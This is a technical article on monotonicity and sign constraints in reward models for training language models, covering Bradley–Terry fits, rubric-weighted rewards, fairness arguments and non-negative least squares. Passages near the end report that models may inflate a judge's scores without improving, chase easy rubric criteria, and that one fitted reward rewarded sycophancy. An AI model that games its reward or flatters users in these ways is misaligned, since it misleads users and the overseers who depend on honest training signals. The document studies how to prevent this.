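# Monotonicity and sign constraints in learned reward functions

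## What the constraint requires of a reward function

A reward model is a function that developers fit to human or AI judgments. It takes a prompt and a language model's response and returns one number, the reward, for how good the response is. Training then pushes the language model toward responses with higher rewards. A monotonicity constraint requires that the fitted function never give a lower reward when a response improves on a property the developers asked for, such as accuracy, and everything else about the response stays the same. In the simplest reward models, which add up weighted scores, this means that the weight on such a property may not be negative.

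### Fitting and using a reward model

Most reward models start from comparisons, because people find it easier to choose between two responses than to write an ideal one. An annotator, who may be a person or another language model, reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better. To turn such choices into numbers, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, set out how it works for language models. If r(a) and r(b) are the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, then

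P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))).

If a has a reward of 2 and b has a reward of 1, the difference is 1, and the formula gives a 73% chance that an annotator picks a. Adding 10 to both rewards leaves this probability unchanged, so comparisons can determine only the differences between rewards. Fitting a reward function means finding the one that makes the recorded choices most probable. If annotators picked a over b in 75 cases out of 100, and there were no other data, the best-fitting difference would be ln(75/25), or about 1.1.

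A reward function can score responses that nobody has compared only if it depends on features of the response. Liu and colleagues point out that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, fitting it is a logistic regression on the differences between the two compared responses' features. In current practice the features come from a pretrained language model. Developers replace its final output layer with one that produces a single number, then train the whole model on comparisons. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, the features are 4,096 numbers, none of them labeled as something like "accuracy".

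The finished reward model has two main uses. In best-of-n sampling, a developer draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward, without changing the language model. Reinforcement learning changes the language model to make responses with high rewards more probable. It usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, because the reward is only an estimate and training can otherwise favor responses that score well because the estimate is wrong. In both uses, the order in which the reward model ranks responses matters most. If it ranks a worse response above a better one, best-of-n returns the worse one, and reinforcement learning makes responses like it more common.

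### Rewards built in two steps

A single number does not reveal why one response beat another. Many developers therefore split the reward in two, using a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good response. A judge, usually a language model, first scores the response on each criterion. A second function then combines the scores. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the common version as a weighted sum:

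reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ,

where s₁ to sₖ are the judge's scores on the k criteria and w₁ to wₖ are the weights.

The weights can come from a person. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on medical and scientific questions with rubrics of 7 to 20 items each. In one version, the judge marked each item as met or unmet, and the weights were 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls to avoid. Dividing by the total weight puts the reward between 0 and 1. A response that meets one essential and one optional item but misses an important one would get 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65. The researchers also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating, which did somewhat better overall but leaves no weights to inspect or constrain.

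Weights can also be estimated from data. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, a statement of how the models should behave, into a rubric of 329 items, and used 89 of them in their experiments. A language model scored candidate responses on each item and separately ranked the same responses by how well they fitted the constitution. The researchers then estimated the weights that best predicted the rankings, using the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to longer rankings. Such a fit doesn't constrain the signs of the weights, so a desirable item can get a negative weight.

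This is easy to rule out for the second step. Its input is a short list of numbers with known meanings, so one can raise accuracy by one point and leave the rest unchanged. A network that reads raw text has no separate input for accuracy. To check whether more accuracy ever lowers its reward, one would need pairs of texts that differ only in accuracy.

Pairs of responses that differ in only one attribute are hard to produce. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, tried to measure how reward models respond to single attributes by having a language model rewrite responses. When they asked GPT-4o to change one attribute, it nearly always corrected the typos as well, so the change in reward mixed the two effects. They therefore had the model rewrite the text a second time to restore the original attribute, and compared the two rewrites so that the side effects cancel on average.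 This gives a usable estimate of an attribute's average effect. Monotonicity, however, has to hold for every response, and an attribute that raises the reward on average can still lower it in many cases.

Another option is to teach the direction through examples. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) consider it intractable to change exactly one attribute of a text, so they use approximate edits. A language model rewrites an answer to be better or worse on one attribute, such as factuality, and the reward model trains on the pair with the better version marked as preferred. The training pairs show the correct direction, but they don't guarantee that the reward will change in that direction on other text.

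The two-step design's guarantee covers only the second step, not the judge. If the judge mistakes a confident error for accuracy, a monotone second step will carry that mistake into the reward. Gaebler and colleagues set a requirement for the first step that they also call monotonicity, which is that a higher score on an item should always indicate more of the behavior it describes. For this reason they score excessively harsh feedback and excessively soft feedback as two items, since good feedback would fall somewhere in the middle of a single scale from harsh to soft. A constraint on the weights makes little sense unless the item scores meet this requirement.

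### The definition

Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, give the standard definition in a paper on models that decide benefits such as credit ratings and scholarships. Let z be the score on one criterion, x all the other inputs, and f the function that combines them. Then f is monotone in z if

f(x, z + d) ≥ f(x, z) for every d above 0, every x and every z.

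Because the definition holds x fixed, it excludes only a loss of reward that comes from the accuracy itself. A function can be monotone in accuracy and still give accurate responses lower rewards on average, as may well happen if the accurate responses in a dataset also tend to be unclear.

When f is differentiable, the constraint requires the slope ∂f/∂z to be at least zero everywhere. In a weighted sum, the slope for criterion j is its weight wⱼ, whatever the scores are, so the constraint reduces to one sign constraint for each criterion, wⱼ ≥ 0.

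Monotonicity is harder to check in nonlinear functions. For two criteria scored from 0 to 1, the reward s₁ + s₂ − 1.5s₁s₂ has slope 1 − 1.5s₂ in s₁, so a better score on the first criterion raises the reward when s₂ is below two-thirds and lowers it when s₂ is above two-thirds. Testing a handful of responses could easily miss the region where the reward falls. Lattices (learned tables of values on a grid) and monotonic neural networks therefore build a guarantee of monotonicity into the form of the function.

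If developers want less of a property, its weight must be at most zero. They can also reverse the scale. Gunjal and colleagues word their pitfalls positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so that meeting the item adds to the reward and every weight can be positive.

Partial monotonicity constrains the direction of some inputs' effects and leaves the others free. A developer who has no view on whether more of an input is better has no basis for constraining its sign. In one version of their reward, Gaebler and colleagues required weights of at least zero on desirable behaviors and at most zero on undesirable ones, but put no constraint on two items, one for liberal and one for conservative argument.

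The definition above is the weak version, which uses ≥. The strict version uses >, so any improvement must raise the reward. A weight of zero satisfies the weak version, so a reward that ignores accuracy is still monotone in accuracy, as is one that gives every response the same number. The weak constraint rules out a penalty for accuracy but does not require any credit for it. The strict version does require credit, but a weight of 0.000001 satisfies it and has almost no effect. Developers who want accuracy to have a practical effect on the reward need a minimum weight, which is a stronger requirement than monotonicity.

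### Dominance

The constraint can also be stated in terms of dominance, which is often easier to picture. One response dominates another if it scores at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. When all the inputs are criteria, a reward function is monotone in each of them exactly when it never gives a dominated response a higher reward than the response that dominates it. If the function is monotone, raising the dominated response's scores to those of the dominating one, one criterion at a time, never lowers the reward, so the dominating response gets at least as much. (The intermediate scores need not belong to any real response, as long as the function gives them a value.) Conversely, raising one criterion with the rest fixed produces scores that dominate the original ones, so a function that never gives the dominated scores a higher reward must be monotone in every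 criterion.

The weak version allows the two responses to tie, while the strict version requires the dominating one to score higher. If some inputs are free, the guarantee holds only for pairs with the same values for those inputs. For instance, if length is a free input and the reward falls with length, a longer response can score lower even if it is better on every criterion.

A single weight with the wrong sign violates the constraint. Suppose a judge scores responses from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clarity and candor about uncertainty, and a fit has produced the weights below.

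| Criterion | Weight | Score of A | Score of B | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Clarity | 0.3 | 4 | 3 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Candor about uncertainty | −0.4 | 5 | 2 | −2.0 | −0.8 |
| Reward | | | | 1.6 | 2.5 |

Response A dominates B because it is equally accurate, clearer and more candid, yet B gets the higher reward. Best-of-n with these two candidates returns B, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives only a 29% chance that an annotator prefers A. If the weight on candor were zero, A would score 3.6 and B 3.3, and any positive weight would widen A's lead. A small negative weight, down to −0.1, would not reverse the ranking of this pair, but it would reverse others, including any two responses that differ only in candor.

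The data can produce weights like this, for example when annotators tend to pick confident answers. Gaebler and colleagues found a real case involving sycophancy, the habit of bending an answer toward the user's opinions, which the constitution discourages. The rubric requires the weight on sycophancy to be at most zero, but it was positive in the reward they fitted to rankings by Google's Gemma 3 12B. The weight was close to zero with rankings by Alibaba's Qwen3 14B and negative with rankings by OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, so the error depended on which model supplied the rankings.

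### Monotonicity in the feedback

Researchers also use "monotonicity" for a different property, one of the learning procedure. If an annotator reports that a is better than b, the score of a should go up. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can fail even in a linear model with two features. Let a have the features (1, 0) and b the features (2, 0), so that their scores are β₁ and 2β₁. To raise a relative to b, the learner has to lower β₁. If β₁ drops from 1 to 0.5, the score of b falls from 2 to 1, but the score of a also falls, from 1 to 0.5. A third response with features (0, 1) and a score of 0.8 now ranks above a, even though the only new comparison favored a.

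Generalized Bradley–Terry models, which also accept graded comparisons such as "slightly better", avoid this. They give each response a separate score, and earlier work had proved them monotone in the feedback. But a response nobody has compared gets a score of zero, so these models cannot generalize. Fageot and colleagues added features, along with a term that pulls similar items toward similar scores, and proved that the models stay monotone for a class of features they call diffusion embeddings. The simplest example sorts items into separate groups, such as videos by YouTube channel, and scores each item as a group score plus an individual remainder. The result does not extend to features in general. In simulations with random features, the condition that guarantees monotonicity became much less likely to hold as the items outnumbered the features.

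Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, studied a broad class of methods that includes Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They proved that adding a comparison that favors response *a* over response *b*, with a very small weight, does not lower *a*'s score relative to *b*'s, provided training has settled at a well-behaved minimum. When the loss is suitably convex, as it typically is for linear rewards, the same holds for any weight. This result does not guarantee that *a*'s own score rises. Their sufficient condition for that involves a matrix with a row for every possible response, and they consider it highly unlikely that language models satisfy the property. In their experiments on six Llama models, single training steps sometimes lowered the score of the chosen response and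 sometimes raised that of the rejected one.

Neither kind of monotonicity implies the other. If the two features in the example above are treated as criteria and both weights must be at least zero, the reward is monotone in the criteria, but the report in favor of a still moves β₁ toward zero, which lowers a's score. The Generalized Bradley–Terry model is monotone in the feedback but ignores the criteria, so enough votes for a dominated response will give it the highest score. From here on, "monotone" refers to how the finished reward changes when a response improves on one of the criteria.

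## The case for ruling out penalties on stated goods

Much of the case for monotonicity constraints comes from researchers at Google who worked on models that score people, products and search results. Wang and Gupta start from a moral rule, "do not penalize good attributes." They call their approach deontological because they judge a decision by whether it follows a rule, while most researchers who study fairness in machine learning judge decisions by their results, usually by comparing averages across groups. A monotonicity constraint applies to each applicant separately, so a better grade cannot lower an applicant's score if the rest of the file stays the same. Gupta and other colleagues had earlier defended the same constraint on practical grounds, as a way to limit the effect of noise and give users a reason to trust a model.

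### The law-school example

Wang and Gupta used the undergraduate grade point averages (GPAs) and law school admission test (LSAT) scores of 27,234 law students to predict whether each would pass the bar exam. They asked readers to imagine a law school using the prediction to award places or scholarships.

A neural network trained on 19,064 of the records penalized some students for doing better. At an LSAT score of 15, it ranked a GPA of 2.7 above a GPA of 3.5. At a GPA of 2.5, it ranked an LSAT score of 10 above a score of 15. Gradient boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, made similar errors. So did a generalized additive model, which adds up one learned curve per input. Constraining both of that model's curves to rise removed the penalties. All four models had nearly the same test accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem.

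The nineteen thousand records are spread very unevenly across the two inputs. The tutorial *Shape Constraints for Ethics with TensorFlow Lattice*, from Google's machine-learning library TensorFlow, repeats the experiment with a training sample of 15,980 students. Their mean LSAT score is 36.8 and the standard deviation is 5.5, so a score of 15 is about four standard deviations below the mean. If the scores were normally distributed, one would expect about half a student to score 15 or lower. The lowest score in the sample is 11, so at least one student is in that range, but probably very few are.

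Training minimizes the total error over all the records, and a few students barely affect that total. The network's predictions for them depend on their few outcomes and on slopes it learned from other students. In such small samples, the group more likely to pass often has the lower pass rate. Suppose that, among students with very low LSAT scores, 70% of those with a GPA of 2.7 pass the bar and 80% of those with a 3.5 do. With four students in each group, there is a 22% chance that more of the 2.7 group pass. With 400 in each, the chance is below one in a thousand.

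A flexible model can bend to fit such an accident, but a weighted sum has only one slope per input, and the thousands of students in the middle largely determine it. Sparse regions are therefore a weaker argument for sign constraints on a linear reward. When a linear reward has a wrong sign, the cause is usually something else, such as biased judgments, a criterion that hardly varies in the data, or two criteria that nearly always rise together.

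Wang and Gupta point out that clean data can produce the same pattern. They imagine a large university that gives every student a 2.7. Its strong students would raise the pass rate at that GPA, and a model that scored 2.7 above 2.9 could be predicting correctly. The reason for imposing the constraint would then be the rule that nobody should lose a place for having better grades, since there would be no estimation error to fix.

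### Noise, bias and known directions

Designers often know whether an input should raise or lower the output before they see any data. *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (Gupta, Cotter and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a used car, whose value should never rise with the kilometers driven if everything else is equal. A model fitted to a small, noisy sample may break this rule, but a monotonicity constraint prevents that by excluding every function that does.

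Ruling out such penalties can also improve predictions. When Gupta and colleagues trained a model on 8,000 examples to decide whether two listings described the same business, dropping the constraint lowered test accuracy from 81.9% to 81.4%, a small but statistically significant loss. *Learning from Sparse Data by Exploiting Monotonicity Constraints* (2012) reports that constrained probabilistic models generalized better in many cases, and that experts find it natural to specify the direction of an effect.

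Ordinary methods against overfitting do not use this knowledge. Narayan and Zhao (2020), in *Adding common sense to machine learning with TensorFlow Lattice*, fitted a curve to recommend coffee shops by distance. The curve was sensible between 5 and 20 kilometers, where they had many examples. Beyond that they had fewer examples, and the curve scored shops 30 kilometers away higher than shops 20 kilometers away. Smoothing the curve did not remove the error, but requiring the score to fall with distance did.

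Wang and Gupta found the same thing in the records of 30,000 Taiwanese credit card users. Only 122 of the training examples involved people three or more months behind on payments. An unconstrained additive model predicted a lower default rate for people five to six months behind than for people two to three months behind. A lender who used this model for credit scores would give some customers better scores for paying later.

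More data would eventually correct errors from noise, but not errors from biased labels, because the new labels would have the same bias. Wang and Gupta illustrate this with a made-up example in which a model learns to score résumés from past ratings. The raters discriminated against older candidates, so the fitted curve falls for people with many years of experience. A constraint that keeps the score from falling as experience rises prevents this. Wang and Gupta concede that it may also lower the measured accuracy, since the test labels come from the same raters. Accuracy on held-out judgments is therefore a poor test of the constraint when those judgments may be biased.

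Gaebler and colleagues found a positive weight on sycophancy in a reward for language models, which is an error of this kind. They argue that the feedback should determine how much each criterion matters and the rubric should determine its direction.

However, the constraint corrects only part of the bias. Where biased ratings fall with experience, the closest monotone curve is usually flat. A candidate with 30 years of experience then scores the same as one with 15, even if fair raters would have given the extra experience some credit.

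### A guarantee for every input

A monotone function is monotone everywhere, including on inputs unlike any in the training data. Wang and Gupta count this as an advantage over statistical measures of fairness, which depend on who is in the population. In their example, men and women have the same distribution of heights, and a sports team selects an equal share of each. The team could do this by accepting every man above the median height and every woman below it, but then it would accept only one sex at any given height.

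A ranking system creates gaps in its own training data because users mostly see the items it already ranks highly. The TensorFlow tutorial *Shape Constraints with TensorFlow Lattice* simulates this with a restaurant search, where the training data include few bad or unpopular restaurants. Boosted trees trained on 162 examples predicted, in parts of that gap, that better ratings or more reviews would reduce clicks, although neither ever reduces clicks in the simulation's formula.

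Constraining a model to the correct direction did not guarantee better predictions overall. The tutorial's first monotone model had a 0.80 chance of scoring a clicked result above an unclicked one, compared with 0.84 for the trees. Monotone models outperformed the trees only when the tutorial added further constraints, such as diminishing returns from extra reviews.

Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Set Functions*, claim that the constraint still helps when the test data differ from the training data. They predicted sales of luxury goods from customer reviews, training on 156 products and testing on a later period. On the training data, an unconstrained neural network had an average error of 562 sales, far lower than the 3,054 of their monotone lattice model. On the later data, the network's error was 8,323, higher than the lattice model's 7,502. The two models also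 differ in design, so the constraint may not explain all of the improvement.

This problem is harder for reward models because reinforcement learning searches for responses with high rewards, which can differ from the kinds that annotators compared. If an unconstrained reward happens to fall as accuracy rises among some of these unfamiliar responses, training will favor the less accurate ones. A reward that is monotone in accuracy never increases when only accuracy falls, even on responses unlike those the annotators compared. Wang and Gupta did not test this, since their models only scored applicants and proposals, but it follows from their definition.

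The rule is also easy to explain. Narayan and Zhao note that a developer can tell users, even before training, that "The learned function never penalizes higher GPA and higher LSAT scores." Gupta and colleagues report that users may refuse a model that isn't guaranteed to behave sensibly on every input. Doctors have similar expectations, and *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) describes using such constraints to correct prostate-cancer models that contradict clinical experience. *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap* (2026) notes that accuracy on familiar data does not measure how constraints help with auditing a model or defending it before a regulator. An auditor can check a weighted sum by reading the signs of its weights, but still has to understand what each input measures.

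### Simpson's paradox and a bound on it

Wang and Gupta do not think monotonicity is enough for responsible AI. Their rule holds only when the other inputs are fixed, so a monotone function can still give a lower average output to the group that has more of a property. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

Suppose a reward depends on whether an answer cites sources and whether it is clear. Citing sources adds 0.1 to the reward in both rows of the table below, so the reward is monotone in citing sources. But only half of the answers with sources are clear, compared with three-quarters of those without.

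| | Reward without sources | Reward with sources | Share of answers without sources | Share of answers with sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.8 | 0.9 | 75% | 50% |
| Unclear | 0.2 | 0.3 | 25% | 50% |
| Average reward | 0.65 | 0.60 | | |

Answers without sources have a higher average reward. A developer who saw only the averages might conclude that the reward penalizes sources, when it penalizes poor clarity.

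Wang and Gupta's Lemma 1 limits how large such a reversal can be. Let j be a lower level of the property and k a higher one, and let x stand for the other inputs. Suppose the reward f is never negative and is monotone in the property. Suppose also that no value of x is more than C times as common at level j as at level k. Then

average of f at level j ≤ C × average of f at level k.

In the example, clear answers are 1.5 times as common without sources as with them (75% compared with 50%), and unclear answers are half as common, so C is 1.5. By the lemma, the average without sources is at most 1.5 × 0.60, or 0.90.

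The first step of the proof adds sources to every answer that lacks them, without changing its clarity. By monotonicity the average cannot fall, and here it rises from 0.65 to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. The second step replaces the 75–25 mix of clear and unclear answers with the 50–50 mix, whose average is 0.60. Each old share is at most 1.5 times the new one, so the old average is at most 1.5 × 0.60 = 0.90.

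If the two groups have the same mix, C is 1 and no reversal is possible. The more the mixes differ, the less the lemma guarantees. The lemma is also poorly suited to rewards learned from comparisons, since these have no natural zero. Adding 10 to every reward in the table changes no ranking, but it raises the limit to 15.9 when the true average is 10.65.

In practice the constraint can still narrow gaps between groups. Wang and Gupta trained models on 619,327 funding requests from schoolteachers and required that a poorer school never score lower, all else equal. With two inputs, the largest gap in favor of richer schools fell from 0.70 percentage points to 0.02. With 28 inputs, it fell only from 0.75 to 0.26. They attribute the smaller drop to a weaker bound when many other inputs can differ.

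They also concede that the method is fully effective only if developers identify and constrain every relevant input. A reward function barred from penalizing candor about uncertainty could still penalize hedging phrases if it treats them as a separate input. The rule also does not apply directly to inputs without an order, such as photographs, voice recordings or the raw text of a response.

### From applicants to optimized rewards

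Only part of the moral argument for the constraint applies to language models, because a response that loses reward has no legitimate complaint, unlike a student who loses a scholarship because of a better grade. With language models, the harm comes through training, since a penalty on candor makes the model less candid with everyone who later uses it.

The constraint prevents this only if the criterion scores stay accurate while the language model trains on them. A bank takes the number of months overdue from its own records, and a borrower can lower it only by paying. But a language model may be able to raise the accuracy score a judge gives it without becoming more accurate. *MetaRubric* (2026) notes that training on rubrics assumes the scores stay accurate, and tests whether judges still give credit for a criterion after the researchers remove the evidence it requires.

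The rubric must also cover the behavior that matters, because training pressure may shift to whatever it omits, as Gaebler and colleagues warn. An admissions model with a missing input makes mistakes about the people who apply, but training against an incomplete rubric can also produce more of the responses whose scores the omission inflates most.

Even when the scores are complete and accurate, the weights must trade off the criteria sensibly. Monotonicity determines which of two responses ranks higher only when one is at least as good as the other on every criterion. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how a model can satisfy easy criteria instead of the one that matters when each earns a fixed share of the reward. With the weights Gunjal and colleagues used, four optional items at 0.3 each outweigh an essential item at 1.0, even though all of those weights have the right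 sign.

Finally, the argument requires that more of each property be better over the whole range that training can reach. Few people would call a student's grades too high, but an answer can contain too many caveats or examples, and a reward constrained to rise with their number could not penalize the excess. Gaebler and colleagues tried to word their criteria to avoid this problem, but they trained on the best responses from fixed pools. They leave open how such rewards behave when a language model keeps generating new responses to raise them.

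## Regression with sign constraints

If a reward is a weighted sum, developers can make it monotone by fitting the weights in the usual way while allowing none of them to be negative. With numerical ratings, this is called non-negative least squares. Suppose a judge has scored each response on k criteria, where sᵢⱼ is the score of response i on criterion j, and an annotator has given response i the rating yᵢ. The fit chooses the weights that

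minimize Σᵢ (yᵢ − w₁sᵢ₁ − … − wₖsᵢₖ)², subject to wⱼ ≥ 0 for every j.

With comparisons, let dᵢⱼ be the preferred response's score on criterion j minus the rejected response's score, in pair i. The sign-constrained Bradley–Terry fit chooses the weights that

minimize Σᵢ ln(1 + e^−(w₁dᵢ₁ + … + wₖdᵢₖ)), subject to wⱼ ≥ 0 for every j.

Gaebler and colleagues put the same kind of constraint on a Plackett–Luce fit to rankings.

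Both problems are convex, so if no small permitted change to the weights improves the fit, no large one does either. A computer can therefore reliably find the best weights.

In the comparison version, non-negative weights can never give a dominated response the higher reward. When annotators prefer one anyway, the model gives their choice a probability of at most 50%, however many of them agree. If some set of weights predicts every choice correctly, doubling those weights always improves the fit, so the weights grow without limit unless the developer caps or penalizes their size.

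### Why a weight stops at zero

With a single criterion, the loss is a bowl-shaped curve. If its minimum is at a weight of −0.2 and the weight can't be negative, the best weight is zero, because the loss increases as the weight rises above −0.2.

With several criteria, the conditions for the best fit are similar. Dessole, Dell'Orto and Marcuzzi (2021), in *The Lawson-Hanson Algorithm with Deviation Maximization*, state them for least squares. Let gⱼ be the average, over all responses, of the score on criterion j times the error that remains (the rating minus the prediction). If gⱼ is positive, raising wⱼ a little improves the fit, and if gⱼ is negative, lowering wⱼ improves it. The weights are optimal exactly when each criterion satisfies one of these conditions:

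- wⱼ > 0 and gⱼ = 0, so no small change in the weight helps.
- wⱼ = 0 and gⱼ ≤ 0, so only a forbidden change could help.

The same conditions hold for the Bradley–Terry fit if gⱼ is the average of dᵢⱼ(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability the model assigns to the annotator's choice in pair i.

If the free fit has a negative weight, at least one weight in the constrained fit must be zero. If all of them were positive, the constraint would allow small changes in every direction, so the constrained fit would be a local minimum of the loss. Because the loss is convex, that minimum would be the free fit, which has a negative weight. Usually the negative weight becomes zero. But when several weights are negative, setting one to zero can make another positive.

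### A negative weight on a criterion that goes with better ratings

Suppose a developer standardizes the ratings and the scores for accuracy and thoroughness, so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Accuracy has a correlation of 0.6 with the rating and thoroughness has a correlation of 0.4, so responses that do better on either criterion tend to get better ratings. The two criteria have a correlation of 0.8 with each other. The free fit solves

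w₁ + 0.8w₂ = 0.6
0.8w₁ + w₂ = 0.4

and gives accuracy a weight of 0.78 and thoroughness a weight of −0.22.

The negative weight arises because thorough responses are mostly accurate too. If thoroughness had no effect of its own, its link with accuracy would still give it a correlation of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 with the rating. The actual correlation is only 0.4, so among equally accurate responses, the more thorough ones get slightly lower ratings. If the correlation between thoroughness and accuracy were 0.5 instead of 0.8, thoroughness's expected correlation with the rating would be 0.3, and it would get a positive weight of 0.13.

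Such a shortfall can have several causes. Annotators may dislike thoroughness once accuracy is equal. Or the judge may give polished prose higher scores on both criteria, in which case subtracting some of the thoroughness score removes part of that error from the accuracy score and improves the prediction, even if annotators like thoroughness. The shortfall may also be due to chance. With 100 rated responses, the standard error of the second weight is about 0.13, so −0.22 is within two standard errors of zero. With 1,000 responses, the standard error is about 0.04, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

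The constrained fit gives accuracy a weight of 0.6 and thoroughness a weight of 0. It meets the conditions above, since g is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for accuracy and 0.4 − 0.48 = −0.08 for thoroughness. The table compares this fit with some alternatives.

| Fit | Weight on accuracy | Weight on thoroughness | Variance in ratings explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.78 | −0.22 | 0.378 |
| Non-negative | 0.60 | 0 | 0.360 |
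| Free, then negative weight replaced by 0 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.328 |
| Thoroughness at least 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.340 |
| Equal weights | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.278 |

The constraint reduces explained variance by less than two percentage points. When criteria overlap this much, very different weights make similar predictions, so the data provide little evidence about the sign.

Replacing the negative weight with zero without refitting does worse, because the weight on accuracy was fitted together with the penalty. In this example, only the scale of the reward is wrong, since accuracy is the only remaining criterion and the ranking stays the same. If more criteria remained, their relative weights would also be wrong.

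A developer who wants thoroughness to count can require a minimum value for its weight, which is the same kind of problem with a different bound. A minimum of 0.1 worsens the fit by another two percentage points here.

### The Lawson–Hanson algorithm

Charles Lawson and Richard Hanson published the standard algorithm for non-negative least squares in 1974. It works out which weights should be zero by adding criteria one at a time:

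1. Set every weight to zero.
2. Compute gⱼ for each criterion whose weight is zero. If none is positive, stop.
3. Otherwise add the criterion with the largest gⱼ, and refit the weights of all the criteria added so far by ordinary least squares.
4. If the refitted weights are all positive, keep them and return to step 2. If not, move from the old weights toward the refitted ones until a weight reaches zero, remove that criterion, refit the rest and repeat this step.

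In the two-criteria example, the algorithm adds accuracy, computes g = −0.08 for thoroughness, and stops. Step 4 matters when an early choice turns out to be wrong. Suppose helpfulness correlates with the rating at 0.55, and accuracy and clarity each correlate with it at 0.5. Helpfulness correlates at 0.6 with each of the other two, which are uncorrelated with each other.

| Weights (helpfulness, accuracy, clarity) | g for the criteria at zero | What happens next |
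|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.55, 0.50, 0.50 | Add helpfulness |
| 0.55, 0, 0 | accuracy 0.17, clarity 0.17 | Add accuracy (the tie makes either choice valid) |
| 0.39, 0.27, 0 | clarity 0.27 | Add clarity; the refit gives −0.18, 0.61, 0.61, so remove helpfulness |
| 0, 0.50, 0.50 | helpfulness −0.05 | Stop |

Helpfulness has the highest correlation with the rating but gets a weight of zero, because accuracy and clarity already account for slightly more than all of that correlation.

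The algorithm always finishes because each round reduces the squared error, so it never returns to the same set of criteria, and there are only finitely many sets. But it can be very slow. Disser and Mosis (2026), in *Wolfe's Minimum-Norm-Point Method Generalizes the Simplex Method*, proved that for every n there is a problem with 2n + 2 weights on which it makes 2ⁿ + n + 1 additions. With 42 weights, that is more than a million. They built these problems to be as hard as possible, and the algorithm is still the basis of the standard routines in MATLAB and SciPy.

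Lawson–Hanson relies on squared error, so the Bradley–Terry fit needs a different method. Developers can use projected gradient descent, which adds a small multiple of gⱼ to each weight, sets any negative weight to zero, and repeats. Correcting negative weights at every step, rather than once at the end, lets the other weights adjust. With small enough steps, the method approaches the best fit without negative weights, if one exists.

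### When the constraint prevents overfitting

With many criteria and few ratings, ordinary regression fits noise. A common remedy is the lasso, which adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty shrinks the weights and sets many to zero, but the developer has to choose λ, usually by trying several values on held-out data. *Sign-constrained least squares estimation for high-dimensional regression* (Meinshausen, 2012) and *Non-negative least squares for high-dimensional linear models* (Slawski and Hein, 2012) independently proved that sign constraints alone can do about as well as the lasso.

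Both results need a condition on the criteria. Scale each criterion so that its mean square is 1, and let cⱼₖ be the average product of criteria j and k. There must be a positive constant ν such that

Σⱼₖ vⱼvₖcⱼₖ ≥ ν for all non-negative v₁, …, vₖ that sum to 1.

In words, no weighted average of the criteria may come close to canceling out. Meinshausen calls this the positive eigenvalue condition.

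The condition matters because regressions often overfit through cancellation. An unconstrained fit can give one criterion a weight of 5 and a near-copy of it −4.9, so that the small difference between them matches noise. If the criteria rise together and all the weights are non-negative, large weights produce large predictions, which fit noise badly. Slawski and Hein show this by analyzing ratings that are pure noise. The squared error then behaves like an ordinary fitting term plus ν times the square of the total weight, so the constraint acts much like a lasso penalty.

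If all k criteria have the same positive correlation ρ with one another, the largest possible ν is ρ + (1 − ρ)/k. For the two criteria above, it is 0.9. For 50 criteria, it is 0.80 if ρ is 0.8, but only 0.02 if they are uncorrelated. In the uncorrelated case, Slawski and Hein show that about half of the irrelevant criteria keep a positive weight. Criteria that trade off against each other are also a problem, because ν is only 0.05 for two criteria with a correlation of −0.9.

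Meinshausen's main theorem bounds the total absolute error in the weights. With probability at least 1 − η, it is at most

K(5/ν + 4/√φ) × sσ/√n, where K² = 2 ln(√2 p / (√π η)).

Here n is the number of ratings, p the number of candidate criteria, s the number that matter and σ the size of the noise. The constant φ comes from a second condition, which the lasso also needs. The number of candidates hardly affects the bound. With η at 0.05, going from 100 candidates to 1,000 raises the bound by about 15%, while quadrupling the ratings halves it. The constants are large, so the theorem is more useful for showing how the error shrinks than for predicting its size.

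The theorem also assumes that the true weights are non-negative and that the relevant ones are not too small. If a true weight is negative, the constraint causes an error that more data cannot remove.

Meinshausen tested the method on 1,000 simulated scenarios of finding faulty nodes in a network from measurements at its edges. Adding a lasso-style limit on the total weight almost never helped. Koike and Tanoue (2017) proved similar bounds for logistic regression in *Oracle inequalities for sign constrained generalized linear models* and ran simulations with 100 observations and up to 1,000 variables. The sign-constrained fit improved relative to the lasso as correlations rose, and tended to beat it when correlations were strongest and only three variables mattered.

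Bradley–Terry with criterion scores is a logistic regression on score differences, so the question for a reward is whether the response that is better on one criterion tends to be better on the others. This is plausible when a judge's overall impression affects every score, but less so when a rubric rewards both brevity and completeness. Developers can compute ν before fitting the model by solving a small convex problem. The question matters most for long rubrics, such as the 89 items that Gaebler and colleagues used. With ten criteria and 50,000 comparisons, overfitting is a minor concern, and the main reason for the constraint is to guarantee monotonicity.

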